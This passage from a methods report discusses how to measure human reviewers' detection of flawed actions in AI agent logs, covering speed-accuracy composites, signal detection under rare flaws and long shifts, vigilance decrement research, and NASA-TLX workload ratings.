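Vandierendonck had reached a less favourable conclusion in his 2021 simulations. BIS and LISAS were unaffected when speed and accuracy changed by equal standardized amounts in opposite directions, but every score changed when he simulated caution with the drift-diffusion model. Liesefeld and Janczyk checked his code and found that his version of BIS used the times of wrong answers instead of correct ones, and the spread of single trials instead of the spread of averages. After both corrections, BIS reduced the effect of caution more than the other scores but did not remove it. They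 also criticize him for simulating people with almost no stable differences in ability, unlike real people. The corrected results still support using BIS only as a partial safeguard.

Vandierendonck recommends presenting the conditions in random order, so that changes in caution affect them all equally. Liesefeld and Janczyk reply that people may still give up early on difficult items in a randomized series, so randomizing does not guarantee equal caution.

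IES is popular partly because of a misunderstanding. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, traced IES to a 1983 book by Townsend and Ashby, who used the ratio only as an illustration. Townsend and Ashby called d' a desirable accuracy measure, but they couldn't use it because their example looked at trials with and without a target separately, so they settled for the share of correct responses. Of 63 papers from 2023 that gave a reason for using IES, in 52 the reason was to control for differences in caution, to measure performance more completely, or both. The book does not support either use, and Liesefeld and colleagues report that BIS served both purposes better in simulations.

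In *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (2018), Vandierendonck applied IES, RCS and LISAS to data from 13 experiments. RCS produced strong effects that neither speed nor accuracy supported more often than the other measures did, and he advised against it. He considered LISAS valid and IES acceptable when errors are few. A team comparing displays would most want a single number when speed and accuracy move in opposite directions, but he judged composites inappropriate in that case.

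BIS also averages zero in every experiment, so scores from two trials of different displays cannot be compared. It gives a standard deviation of time the same weight as a standard deviation of accuracy, however serious a missed flaw is for the team. Standardizing d_a instead of the share correct would deal with rare flaws, but these simulations did not test that version. Liesefeld and Janczyk consider fitting the drift-diffusion model far superior where its assumptions hold, and offer BIS for cases where they may not hold.

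### Bits per action

Information theory offers a measure with no arbitrary weights. Before anyone inspects an action, there is some uncertainty about whether it is flawed. The mutual information between the flag and the truth is the average amount by which knowing the reviewer's decision reduces that uncertainty, in bits:

I = h(pH + (1 − p)F) − [p·h(H) + (1 − p)·h(F)]

where h(x) = −x·log₂x − (1 − x)·log₂(1 − x). For the old display, h(0.105) is 0.485 and the bracket is 0.355, which leaves 0.130 bits per action. B gives 0.135 bits and C gives 0.186. With one action in ten flawed, the total uncertainty is h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the flags remove 28% of it with the old display, 29% with B and 40% with C. Unlike percent correct, this measure gives nothing to a reviewer who passes everything, since those decisions carry no information.

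Dividing the information per action by inspection time gives an information rate. At 60 seconds per action, it is 7.8 bits an hour for the old display, 8.1 for B and 11.2 for C. In the drift-diffusion example, less caution raises the rate only from 1.5 to 1.7 bits a minute, while better evidence raises it to 4.3. This change in caution therefore affects the information rate much less than it affects IES, RCS or LISAS. Great caution does lower the rate, however, because the last few errors take a long time to eliminate.

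In *Using Information Theory to Measure Psychophysical Performance*, Stone (2021) includes response times in the measure because how long a person takes also reveals something about what they saw. Five people judged which of two faces was wider. Their answers alone carried 0.97 bits per trial about the difference in width, their response times alone carried 0.075, and the two together carried 1.62. The mean decision time was 0.63 seconds, so the combined rate was 2.56 bits a second. Stone says this makes the measure immune to speed-accuracy trade-offs, but the experiment did not test that by varying how much people favoured speed.

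His conversion from d' to bits, ½·log₂(1 + d'²), does not suit the log either, because it assumes a signal that varies continuously, while the log records a yes-or-no state that is usually "sound". For the old display it would give 1.10 bits, more than twice the uncertainty about that state.

A score in bits doesn't depend on how harmful each kind of error is. At the threshold that maximizes H − F, reviewers using the old display catch 83 flaws with 154 false alarms, and their flags carry 0.130 bits, the same as with 60 hits and 45 false alarms. A team that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would strongly prefer the 83 hits, and one that considers it twice as bad would prefer the 60. A reviewer who got every decision wrong, flagging every sound action and passing every flawed one, would still score the full 0.469 bits, because anyone who knew this could recover the right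 answers by reversing each decision.

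## Rare flaws and long watches

In the log used so far, one action in ten is flawed and the reviewers never tire. In real monitoring, flaws are usually rarer, perhaps one in a hundred actions or one in ten thousand, and a shift lasts for hours. Rare flaws and long shifts both tend to lower the hit rate with any display, so a display can look good simply because people tested it for twenty minutes on a log full of flaws.

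### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people who search images often miss targets that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40% across a wide range of tasks.

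Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a T among 24 similar shapes. A T was present in half the displays in one block and a tenth in the other, with 27 targets in each. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.56 when targets were common and 0.40 when they were rare.

The effect is hard to remove. Peltier and Becker recount seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in 2007, among them pairing searchers, slowing their answers and adding other, more frequent targets. The only one that raised the hit rate for rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback between long runs with few targets and no feedback. It also raised false alarms, so it seems to have moved the criterion, much as display B did.

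### What the 2026 meta-analysis found

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search at low prevalence (1–30%) with the same kind of search at medium prevalence (40–60%). They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation across people.

For the criterion, c, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The difference is medium prevalence minus low prevalence, so a negative g means that people were stricter when targets were rare. For d', g was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is no reliable change. Because g is measured in standard deviations, a g of this size for the criterion means that c rose by 0.54 if, for example, people's criteria have a standard deviation of 0.3.

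Feedback after every trial increased the shift by 0.97 compared with no feedback (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues think this is because, when targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that no target was present. Feedback after each block made no detectable difference, but all six estimates came from one publication. When people classify single items without feedback, the shift can reverse, so that they count more doubtful cases as targets as clear ones become rare. In search tasks without feedback, recent studies have mostly found no reliable shift in either direction.

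Log reviewers get feedback that fits none of these categories. They learn from follow-up which of their flags were false alarms, but usually nobody tells them which flaws they missed. This might push them towards a stricter criterion, since the corrections they receive are mostly about flagging too much.

The shift also grew with the gap in prevalence, by 0.054 for each percentage point. By this linear rule, 1% prevalence is hardly worse than 5%, since the four extra points add only 0.22 to g. But other work on very rare targets found that hit rates fall with the logarithm of prevalence, so each tenfold drop in prevalence lowers them by about the same amount. The two rules differ most at the very low prevalences where much monitoring is done. Most of the pooled studies used 2–5%, and few went below 1%, so any figure for one flaw in a thousand is largely guesswork.

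The average of 1.80 may also be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Caruso and colleagues instead attribute the larger shifts to real differences between the studies. The direction of the shift is more certain, because they predict a stricter criterion in nearly all future studies of this kind (95% prediction interval −3.50 to −0.10). The shift was not reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices.

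### Tested at 50%, used at 1%

If d' stays about the same when flaws become rare, a trial at 50% prevalence can still estimate it. But the hit rate from such a trial is a poor guide to real work, and even the ranking of two displays can change there.

Suppose that, with either display, reviewers flag 17% of sound actions in a trial where half the actions are flawed, and 2.6% at work, where one in a hundred is. Suppose also that the two displays' curves cross, as in the earlier case with a z-ROC slope of 0.6 for the old display and 1 for B. In the trial, reviewers catch 83% of flaws with B and 75% with the old display. At work, they catch 48% with B and 53% with the old display, so choosing the display that did better in the trial would lead to more missed flaws.

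The prevalence of flaws affects a reviewer's results even if the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) stay the same. At the old display's usual rates (H = 0.60, F = 0.05), 92% of flags are correct when half the actions are flawed, but only 11% are correct when one in a hundred is. If each flag takes ten minutes to follow up, B and the old display produce almost the same number of detections per reviewer hour at 50% prevalence (4.25 and 4.24). At 1%, B produces about a tenth fewer than the old display (0.21 against 0.23).

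Highlights lose value in the same way. With the highlighter from the earlier example, 89% of highlights would mark real flaws in the trial, but only 7.5% would at work. Reviewers who learned to trust it in the trial would need to demand more evidence at work before flagging a highlighted action, and the trial doesn't show how much they will adjust.

Testing at the true prevalence avoids these problems but takes a long time. Peltier and Becker needed 54 trials to show 27 targets at 50% prevalence and would need 2,700 at 1%. Seeding extra flaws saves time but raises the prevalence that reviewers experience.

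### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated the operators' task with a clock hand that moved in regular steps. Participants watched it for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

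*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback reduced or removed the decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to pay attention did not. People are therefore likely to monitor a display better in a ten-minute demonstration than over a long watch.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the decrement comes from lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, although hits hardly fell in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d' fell, even when people had to choose which of several intervals contained the signal, a task in which the criterion plays no part. In the 1970s Swets, a founder of signal detection theory, reviewed dozens of studies. He concluded that the criterion nearly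 always became stricter, while d' fell only in some tasks, by about 20%.

Parasuraman then tried to identify those tasks. In his analysis, d' fell only when events came at least every 2.5 seconds and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that d' declined in most of them. The average drop was 0.71 in units of the statistical error within each study. They concluded that watchers lose sensitivity in far more situations than Parasuraman had thought.

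In their breakdown, the average decline for fast streams of letters, digits or other symbols was 0.76 when people had to remember the standard and 0.47 when everything they needed was in view. A log display that shows the permitted value beside the actual one also removes the need to remember the standard, so it might reduce the decline. But the 0.76 average comes from only five conditions, and there was no such difference for fast streams of lights or sounds.

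### When false alarms cannot fall any further

The dispute turns partly on arithmetic. Suppose a watcher raises no false alarms in 200 sound events. With the usual correction, F is 0.5/200, or 0.25%, and z(0.0025) is −2.81. If the hit rate falls from 80% to 60% during the watch and there are still no false alarms, d' falls from

0.84 + 2.81 = 3.65

to

0.25 + 2.81 = 3.06.

The whole drop of 0.59, which looks like a loss of sensitivity, comes from the change in z(H). With 2,000 sound events and no false alarms, the same hits would give d' values of 4.32 and 3.73, which also differ by 0.59. When F stays at its corrected minimum, d' is z(H) plus a constant, so it measures only the hit rate.

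A stricter criterion would produce the same data. If the watcher's true d' stays at 4.0, a hit rate of 80% goes with a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, and a hit rate of 60% goes with a false-alarm rate of 0.009%. The chance of seeing no false alarms in 200 events is 85% in the first case and 98% in the second. The stricter criterion reduces false alarms from about one in 1,300 events to one in 11,000, but a sample of 200 is too small to show the change.

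Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this objection in 2016, arguing that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people raise hardly any false alarms, which makes a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity. In their experiment, as Klein and Feltmate describe it, people watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for the second group some named creatures without four legs, which people mistook for targets more easily. d' declined in both groups when it was calculated from all the words. When the researchers used only the targets and the names of the similar creatures, the criterion became stricter and d' did not decline.

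Fraulini et al. (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings* that the experiment was not suited to measuring these changes in vigilance tasks and that the analysis misrepresented how they would appear. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported declines are artefacts but think rejecting them all is unwarranted. The floor argument does not apply to Mackworth and Taylor's result, for example, because most of their conditions produced plenty of false alarms. It does weaken any average, including See and colleagues' 0.71, to the extent that the average includes studies with few or no false alarms.

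### Lapses

Watchers may also stop attending for a while. A reviewer who daydreams through a quarter of the log flags nothing in that quarter, so hits and false alarms both fall by a quarter. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, but d' and c do not account for it.

The old display shows how the three causes differ. Suppose its reviewers catch 60 of 100 flaws early in a shift and 45 of 100 late in the shift:

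| Late in the shift | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For comparison: early in the shift | 60 | 45 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Stricter criterion | 45 | 19 | 1.90 | 1.07 |
| No attention to a quarter of the log | 45 | 34 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
| Lost sensitivity, same F | 45 | 45 | 1.52 | 0.89 |

An analyst who calculated d' and c for the inattentive reviewers would report a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither had changed while they were paying attention. The analyst could use false alarms to distinguish the causes only in a large sample, because chance could easily hide the difference between 34 and 45 false alarms in a single log.

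Psychometric curves are a better way to detect lapses. The researcher varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people respond at each strength. Lost sensitivity makes the curve flatter, and a stricter criterion shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses make it level off below 100%, because people miss even obvious signals. A team can apply this by checking whether reviewers miss blatant flaws more often late in a shift.

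*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence for all three causes: lapses, a stricter criterion and lost sensitivity. Later studies have mostly supported only the first two. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles and colleagues, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence for lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only weak evidence for lost sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task. An earlier analysis of those data had found a decline in sensitivity, but according to Klein and Feltmate, the curves pointed to lapses instead.

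The hardest test so far is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026). Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in flickering noise 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence against one and decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses. They also traced an earlier study's apparent loss of sensitivity to a misspecified model.

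Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, required an answer to every image, so that a missing response would not be counted as a "no". The criterion rose by 0.07 in each block of about five minutes, and d' did not change detectably. People also left more images unanswered as time went on, but this did not cause the shift in criterion.

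Some recent results still suggest that sensitivity itself declines. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d' fell by 1.09 standard deviations over an 18-minute task, but by only 0.40 when people received feedback. Those d' values come directly from hits and false alarms, so lapses could account for part of the fall. In the editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) doubt that any single explanation will cover all tasks. When items stay on screen and the reviewer makes a decision about each, a stricter criterion and lapses now look like more probable causes of declining detection than a loss of sensitivity.

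Rarity may partly explain the stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggested that people begin a watch expecting too many targets and respond less often as they learn how rare targets are. Reviewers who have just trained on a log full of flaws would start their first real shift with the same mistaken expectation, and their hit rate would fall as they corrected it.

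### Streams without separate items

In a log of 1,000 actions, 900 of them sound, the false-alarm rate F is the number of sound actions flagged divided by 900. F can't be calculated for someone watching a live feed of an agent's activity, because nobody can count how many times the watcher correctly did nothing.

Suppose a reviewer watches an eight-hour feed that contains 12 flawed events. The reviewer flags 30 times, catching nine of the events and raising 21 false alarms. An analyst can create items by cutting the feed into equal pieces and treating each piece as flawed or sound. The length of the pieces is arbitrary, but d' depends on it. With one-minute pieces, the false-alarm rate F is 4.5% and d' is 2.37. With six-second pieces, d' is 3.30, and with one-second pieces it is 3.86. An analyst can use d' to compare two displays only by cutting both feeds in the same way, and even then the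 value of d' means little by itself.

It is safer to report the hit rate along with false alarms per hour, here 75% and 2.6. This pair does not require a count of sound items, but it does require a response window, the time after a flawed event within which a flag counts as a hit. The same 30 flags could produce any of these results:

| Response window | Hits (of 12) | Hit rate | False alarms per hour |
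|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 7 | 58% | 2.9 |
| 1 minute | 9 | 75% | 2.6 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 83% | 2.5 |

A short window penalises a slow flag twice, as a miss and as a false alarm. A display that makes reviewers open a panel before they flag could therefore appear to cause misses when it only causes delays. A long window gives credit for luck. If false alarms come at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance that at least one falls in a window of w hours is

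1 − e^(−rw)

At 2.5 false alarms an hour, the chance of at least one in a five-minute window is 19%, so a reviewer who noticed nothing would still be credited with catching about one flaw in five. At ten an hour the chance is 57%, so a display that only encourages flagging also gains hits by chance. The window should be the time within which a flag is still useful, for instance before the agent's change takes effect, and the team should set it before seeing any results.

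The team also has to decide how to count repeated flags for one event, and whether the clock stops while the reviewer follows up a flag. When reviewers watch several feeds at once, the false-alarm rate depends on whether the team divides by hours of feed or hours of reviewer time. If the eight hours came from watching four agents side by side for two hours, the 21 false alarms come to 2.6 per hour of feed but 10.5 per hour of the reviewer's time. At five minutes each, following them up would take 52 minutes for every hour of watching.

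A free-response curve is the equivalent of an ROC curve for streams rather than separate items. It plots the hit rate against false alarms per hour as the reviewer becomes more willing to flag. Confidence ratings can supply the points. If the reviewer was sure about six of the nine hits and four of the 21 false alarms, the curve passes through a hit rate of 50% at 0.5 false alarms per hour and 75% at 2.6.

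The horizontal axis has no natural end because there is no limit to how often a reviewer can flag, so the area under the curve depends on where the analyst stops. There is also no fixed diagonal for chance, because random flagging follows the formula above and changes with the window. Analysts can avoid the first problem by comparing hit rates at a false-alarm rate the team can handle, and reduce the second by using the same window for both displays. Effective throughput is then the number of feeds a reviewer can watch at once while the hit rate and the false alarms per reviewer hour stay at their stated levels.

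### Rare targets that never stop moving

Researchers can also use continuous feeds to test explanations of the low-prevalence effect. A lower quitting threshold explains part of the effect in still images, but a continuous feed has no separate searches to quit. The effect should therefore be smaller in continuous feeds if early quitting causes most of it.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, compared the two situations online. In the moving version, shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, with 24 visible at any time and each taking about six seconds to cross. People pressed a key when they saw the target letter. In the still version, people saw 240 arrays for six seconds each and answered "present" or "absent". A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods, though people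 in the moving version could not see where one period ended and the next began.

Across the 193 people in the analysis, the hit rate was 48.4% at the higher prevalence and 43.5% at the lower one. The difference was about the same for moving and still displays. A second experiment with 115 people used two target letters, one in 40% of the periods and the other in 10%. A target was therefore present in half the periods, which gave people no reason to quit early, but they still found the rarer letter less often (36.8% against 41.4%).

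Becker and colleagues propose an activation threshold instead. In this account, each shape attracts attention according to how conspicuous it is and how much it resembles the target, and people examine only the shapes above the threshold. When targets are rare, the threshold rises and people examine fewer shapes.

The experiments did not measure activation, so they support this explanation mainly by making quitting less plausible. There was no eye tracking, so some participants may have "quit" by looking away from the screen. The effect was also small, about five percentage points, so a reduction in it would have been hard to detect. Given the meta-analysis, a small effect was to be expected because the participants received no feedback on their accuracy.

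A stricter criterion for each shape could also explain the misses. False alarms did not differ detectably with prevalence, but in the moving version of the first experiment they averaged only 1.6%, so they had little room to fall. The still version had far more false alarms (18.7%) and more hits (51.6% against 40.2%). Becker and colleagues attribute that difference to a stricter criterion in the moving version, although the 1.6% depends on their choice of six-second periods.

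People spotted moving targets mostly in the upper middle of the screen, as if they kept their eyes there and waited for shapes to drift past. Becker and colleagues warn that watchers are more likely to miss targets that stay in the lower part of a moving display.

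## Measuring the workload behind the performance

Suppose a team builds two versions of display C. One shows, beside each action, the list of folders the agent may change. The other requires reviewers to read the list at the start of a shift and remember it. Reviewers reach a d' of 2.29 at 60 seconds per action with both versions. Those who have to remember the list are probably working harder to get the same result, but neither d' nor inspection time measures the extra effort.

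Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defines workload as the burden a person bears to reach a particular level of performance. Workload therefore depends on the person as well as the display, and a veteran and a newcomer can reach the same hit rate on the same log with very different workloads. People can protect their performance for a while by trying harder, so hits may hold steady until the reviewers have no more effort to add. The difference in workload may only affect their hit rates later, when the shift drags on or a second log arrives.

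### Six ratings and fifteen comparisons

Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University developed the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, in the 1980s, and it is now the usual way to measure workload. They started with ten factors that people had rated in 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation, and ended with six scales.

After a task, a person marks each scale between 0 and 100. The person also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it. These are one reviewer's invented answers after a session with the log:

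| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, operating controls | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the task's goals, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
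| Effort | How hard it was to reach that performance | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Sum | | 295 | 15 | 915 |

The weighted score is 915/15 = 61.0. The raw score ignores the pairwise choices and is the plain average of the ratings, 295/6 = 49.2. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which lowers the raw score but doesn't affect the weighted one. Without that scale, the plain average would be 57.0. A NASA-TLX score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the version used.

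Five of the scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor. A satisfied reviewer who misses this and marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to the raw score, which could easily exceed the real difference between two displays. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a critique for researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) report that De Waard and Lewis-Evans warned of such slips in 2014.

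A score of 61 means little on its own. Babaei and colleagues cite a survey of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another survey in which scores ranged from 6 to 88. Two groups of people who had only waited scored 12.0 and 14.8. A rise from 60 to 80 also does not mean that workload rose by a third, because the relation between workload and ratings seems to follow an S-shaped curve. It is more useful to compare scores from similar reviewers who did the same job with different displays.

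### The weights and the form

The 15 choices give reviewers less control over the weights than they seem to. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues point out in *Weight watchers* (2021) that reviewers cannot call two scales equally important. A reviewer who chooses consistently, so that picking A over B and B over C also means picking A over C, always ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the example. The top scale then gets a third of the total weight, however much more important the reviewer thinks it is, and the bottom scale gets none, even if the reviewer thinks it is only slightly less important than the next one.

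The weighted score can therefore leave out work that a new display adds. If the display needs much more scrolling and clicking, physical demand might rise from 10 to 40. The raw score would rise by five points, but the weighted score would stay at 61.0 as long as physical demand kept its weight of 0.

Virtanen and colleagues propose two replacements from decision analysis. In the simpler one, Swing, the person gives 100 points to the most important scale and fewer to the others, with ties allowed. Each scale's weight is its points divided by the total. Suppose the reviewer gives mental demand 100 points, temporal demand and effort 20 each, performance and frustration 10 each, and physical demand none. Mental demand then has a weight of 63%, which the pairwise method cannot produce, and the score is 65.0.

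Many researchers drop the weights. Hart and Staveland introduced them to reduce the spread between people's scores, but a 1991 analysis by Nygren, cited by Babaei and colleagues, found that the reduction came from averaging several ratings, not from the weights. Dropping them also spares participants some annoyance. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports an online survey in which the full procedure was slightly more taxing than a shortened one because people found it frustrating, not because it took longer.

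Virtanen and colleagues accept raw scores only where all six scales matter about equally, which is hardly the case for people reading a log at a desk. Still, a team comparing displays loses little by using raw scores if it also publishes the six average ratings, since readers can then apply their own weights.

The form also varies. Hart and Staveland used an unmarked 12-centimetre line for each scale. Babaei and colleagues found two versions on NASA's website with different end labels, and a description of 7-point scales although the form has 21 steps. They also cite an experiment in which people reported a higher workload on a computer than on paper after the same task. *Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper, adds that the visual design of the scales and the rounding of marks can change the results. If one analyst rounds every mark up to the next multiple of five and another rounds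 to the nearest multiple, their averages will differ by about 2.5 points. Most of these errors cancel out if a team uses the same form and rounding rule for both displays.

### Workload or perceived difficulty?

A more serious doubt is what people have in mind when they mark the scales. McKendrick and Cherry (2018) examined the claim that people rate how difficult a task seemed rather than the workload they experienced. In their spatial memory task, the questionnaire failed a test of whether it measured workload, and participants understood the scales in different ways. The distinction between difficulty and workload matters for a display because a reviewer can find a log very difficult and choose not to work hard on it.

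Some evidence supports the claim. The usability firm MeasuringU found a strong correlation between NASA-TLX and a single question about how easy a task was, but its study had only ten participants, and difficult tasks usually take more effort. In Hart and Staveland's own validation study, in which six men did 13 tasks, ratings of mental demand and effort correlated at 0.76, so the raters evidently did not separate the two very sharply.

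Hart and Staveland had conceded much of this from the start. They wrote that one person may rate workload by the difficulty of the task and another by the effort spent on it, and that nobody can tell from the number which they used. They argued in defence that people still rank tasks by workload quite consistently, and that with six named scales everyone at least knows what to consider.

Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, note that earlier statistical work cast doubt on whether the six scales measure a single underlying workload. They replaced the frustration and performance scales with scales for emotional demand and for the demand of monitoring one's own performance. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires, rates the original index at only 38% on a checklist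 of good practice in developing scales.

In 2014 de Winter suggested that NASA-TLX owes some of its popularity to the "Matthew effect", by which well-known things become better known. NASA could reach a wide audience, and NASA-TLX became the obvious choice whether or not it was the best one. In their published response, de Waard and Lewis-Evans agreed that its dominance makes any alternative look wrong. They thought it simplistic to expect one questionnaire to capture something as changeable as workload, and recommended combining ratings with performance and physiological signals.

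De Winter did not argue that people should abandon the scale. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes the pragmatic defence that a measure can be useful because it predicts something important, such as errors, even if nobody can say exactly what it represents. A team can test this defence. If the display with the lower ratings also lets reviewers take on more work before they start missing flaws, the ratings were worth collecting.

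### A review of 75 papers and an experiment with 98 people

Babaei and colleagues looked at how researchers use NASA-TLX in papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload, only two used anything other than NASA-TLX. The team then closely read a random sample of 75 papers, which together used 22 terms for what the questionnaire measured. Only 14 reported using raw scores, and only two reported using weighted ones. Fourteen used altered scales, and 20 did not calculate an overall score.

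They also ran an online experiment to test whether ratings rise with difficulty. Participants typed with a single key, pressing it when a moving highlight reached the group of letters they wanted. The highlight moved every second for half of the participants and every half second for the other half. People using the faster version needed an average of 11.8 highlight steps per character instead of 5.6, so Babaei and colleagues concluded that it was harder. But the average raw score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, and the difference was not significant. With about 49 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly seven points, so the hard version is very unlikely to have raised the ratings by much.

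The scores also correlated only weakly with other measures. The correlation was −0.23 with typing speed and 0.23 with a newer questionnaire on which people rate the demands on separate mental resources, such as short-term memory.

The experiment is less damaging than it looks. The easy group's 5.6 steps took 5.6 seconds at one second per step, while the hard group's 11.8 steps took 5.9 seconds at half a second per step. People in the hard group missed the right moment more often, but the highlight came round again twice as fast, so they typed at nearly the same speed and may not have found the task much harder. Each person also used only one version and had nothing to compare it with, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers who use both the old display and a new one can compare them, so their ratings may well be more sensitive.

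### When people do better and feel worse

Even accurate ratings would not always agree with performance. In *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, Yeh and Wickens (1984) call it "dissociation" when people perform better on one of two tasks but rate it as harder.

In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Wickens and Yeh (1988) explain why performance and subjective workload ratings can diverge. Performance depends on how much effort people invest, how much it helps, and whether several activities compete for the same mental resources. Ratings rise with total effort and demands on working memory, and respond less to competition for resources.

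The earlier report contains the experiments behind this theory, each with about 15 people who steered a cursor, searched their memory for items, or did both. In one comparison, participants steered better and rated the workload higher when they could reduce an unpleasant tone by steering more accurately. Similarly, if a manager announces that results with the new display will count towards bonuses, d' and rated workload could both rise, whatever the display.

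Dividing attention had a similar effect. People did slightly better on an easy steering task combined with an easy memory task than on one hard steering task, but they rated the combination as more demanding. Reviewers might therefore find evidence spread over several simple panels harder to use than one crowded panel, even if they catch more flaws with the simple panels.

One of the experiments compared display aids directly. The cursor was hard to control, and the aids were meant to help. The first was a second symbol that predicted where the cursor would go, and the second built similar information into the cursor itself. The scores are in standard units, and lower is better in both columns:

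| | Steering error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Separate predictor symbol | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| Information built into the cursor | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Ratings alone would have made the two aids look equal, although only the predictor helped much. Yeh and Wickens attribute the mismatch to the effort of watching two symbols, which offset some of the relief. They had also expected ratings to reflect the demands of perceiving and thinking more than those of responding by hand, but most of their comparisons showed no such difference or the reverse.

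Workload ratings and performance often change together. In *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, Casper had 18 people judge the lengths of lines, and d', reaction time and ratings all changed with the difficulty of the task.

Two of the scales in the overall NASA-TLX score can also cancel each other out. Of the ten performance measures that Matthews and colleagues list, people with higher overall scores performed significantly worse on only four. In a 12-minute vigilance task with 342 people, the correlation between the overall score and d' was −0.01. People who rated their own performance as poor had a lower d' (−0.42), but those who reported more effort had a higher one (0.23). Both ratings raise the overall score, so the average hid both relationships. However, these correlations compare different people, so they provide little evidence of how one reviewer's ratings would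 change with a new display.

### Measuring spare capacity

Someone who rates a task at 61 may have plenty of capacity left or hardly any. A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. Reviewers could press a key whenever they hear a tone, while they keep reviewing as before. If they respond in 0.5 seconds when the folder list is on screen and in 0.7 seconds when they have to remember it, with the same hits, false alarms and inspection time, remembering the list leaves them less capacity. According to Matthews and colleagues, such reaction times can reveal a change even when people keep up their performance on the main task. The measure fails if reviewers neglect the log to catch the tones, so the team also has to check H and F during the test.

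The secondary task also has to draw on the same capacity that the team wants to measure. In Yeh and Wickens's experiments, steering a cursor interfered more with memory for spatial material than with memory for words. A reviewer who is busy reading might likewise respond quickly to tones but be unable to read another line of the log. Short written queries are therefore a better test of whether reviewers could read more.

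Other questionnaires have much the same limits as NASA-TLX. With the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), people first sort 27 cards by workload, one for each combination of low, medium or high time load, mental effort and stress. After each task they rate the three factors, and their score depends on where they ranked that combination. Hart and Staveland, who were proposing a rival scale, objected that three levels are too coarse and that the three factors overlapped heavily in their data. They also reported that when a tracking task became harder and performance clearly changed, the change in difficulty explained only 9% of the variation in scores on their own earlier scale and 6% on SWAT.

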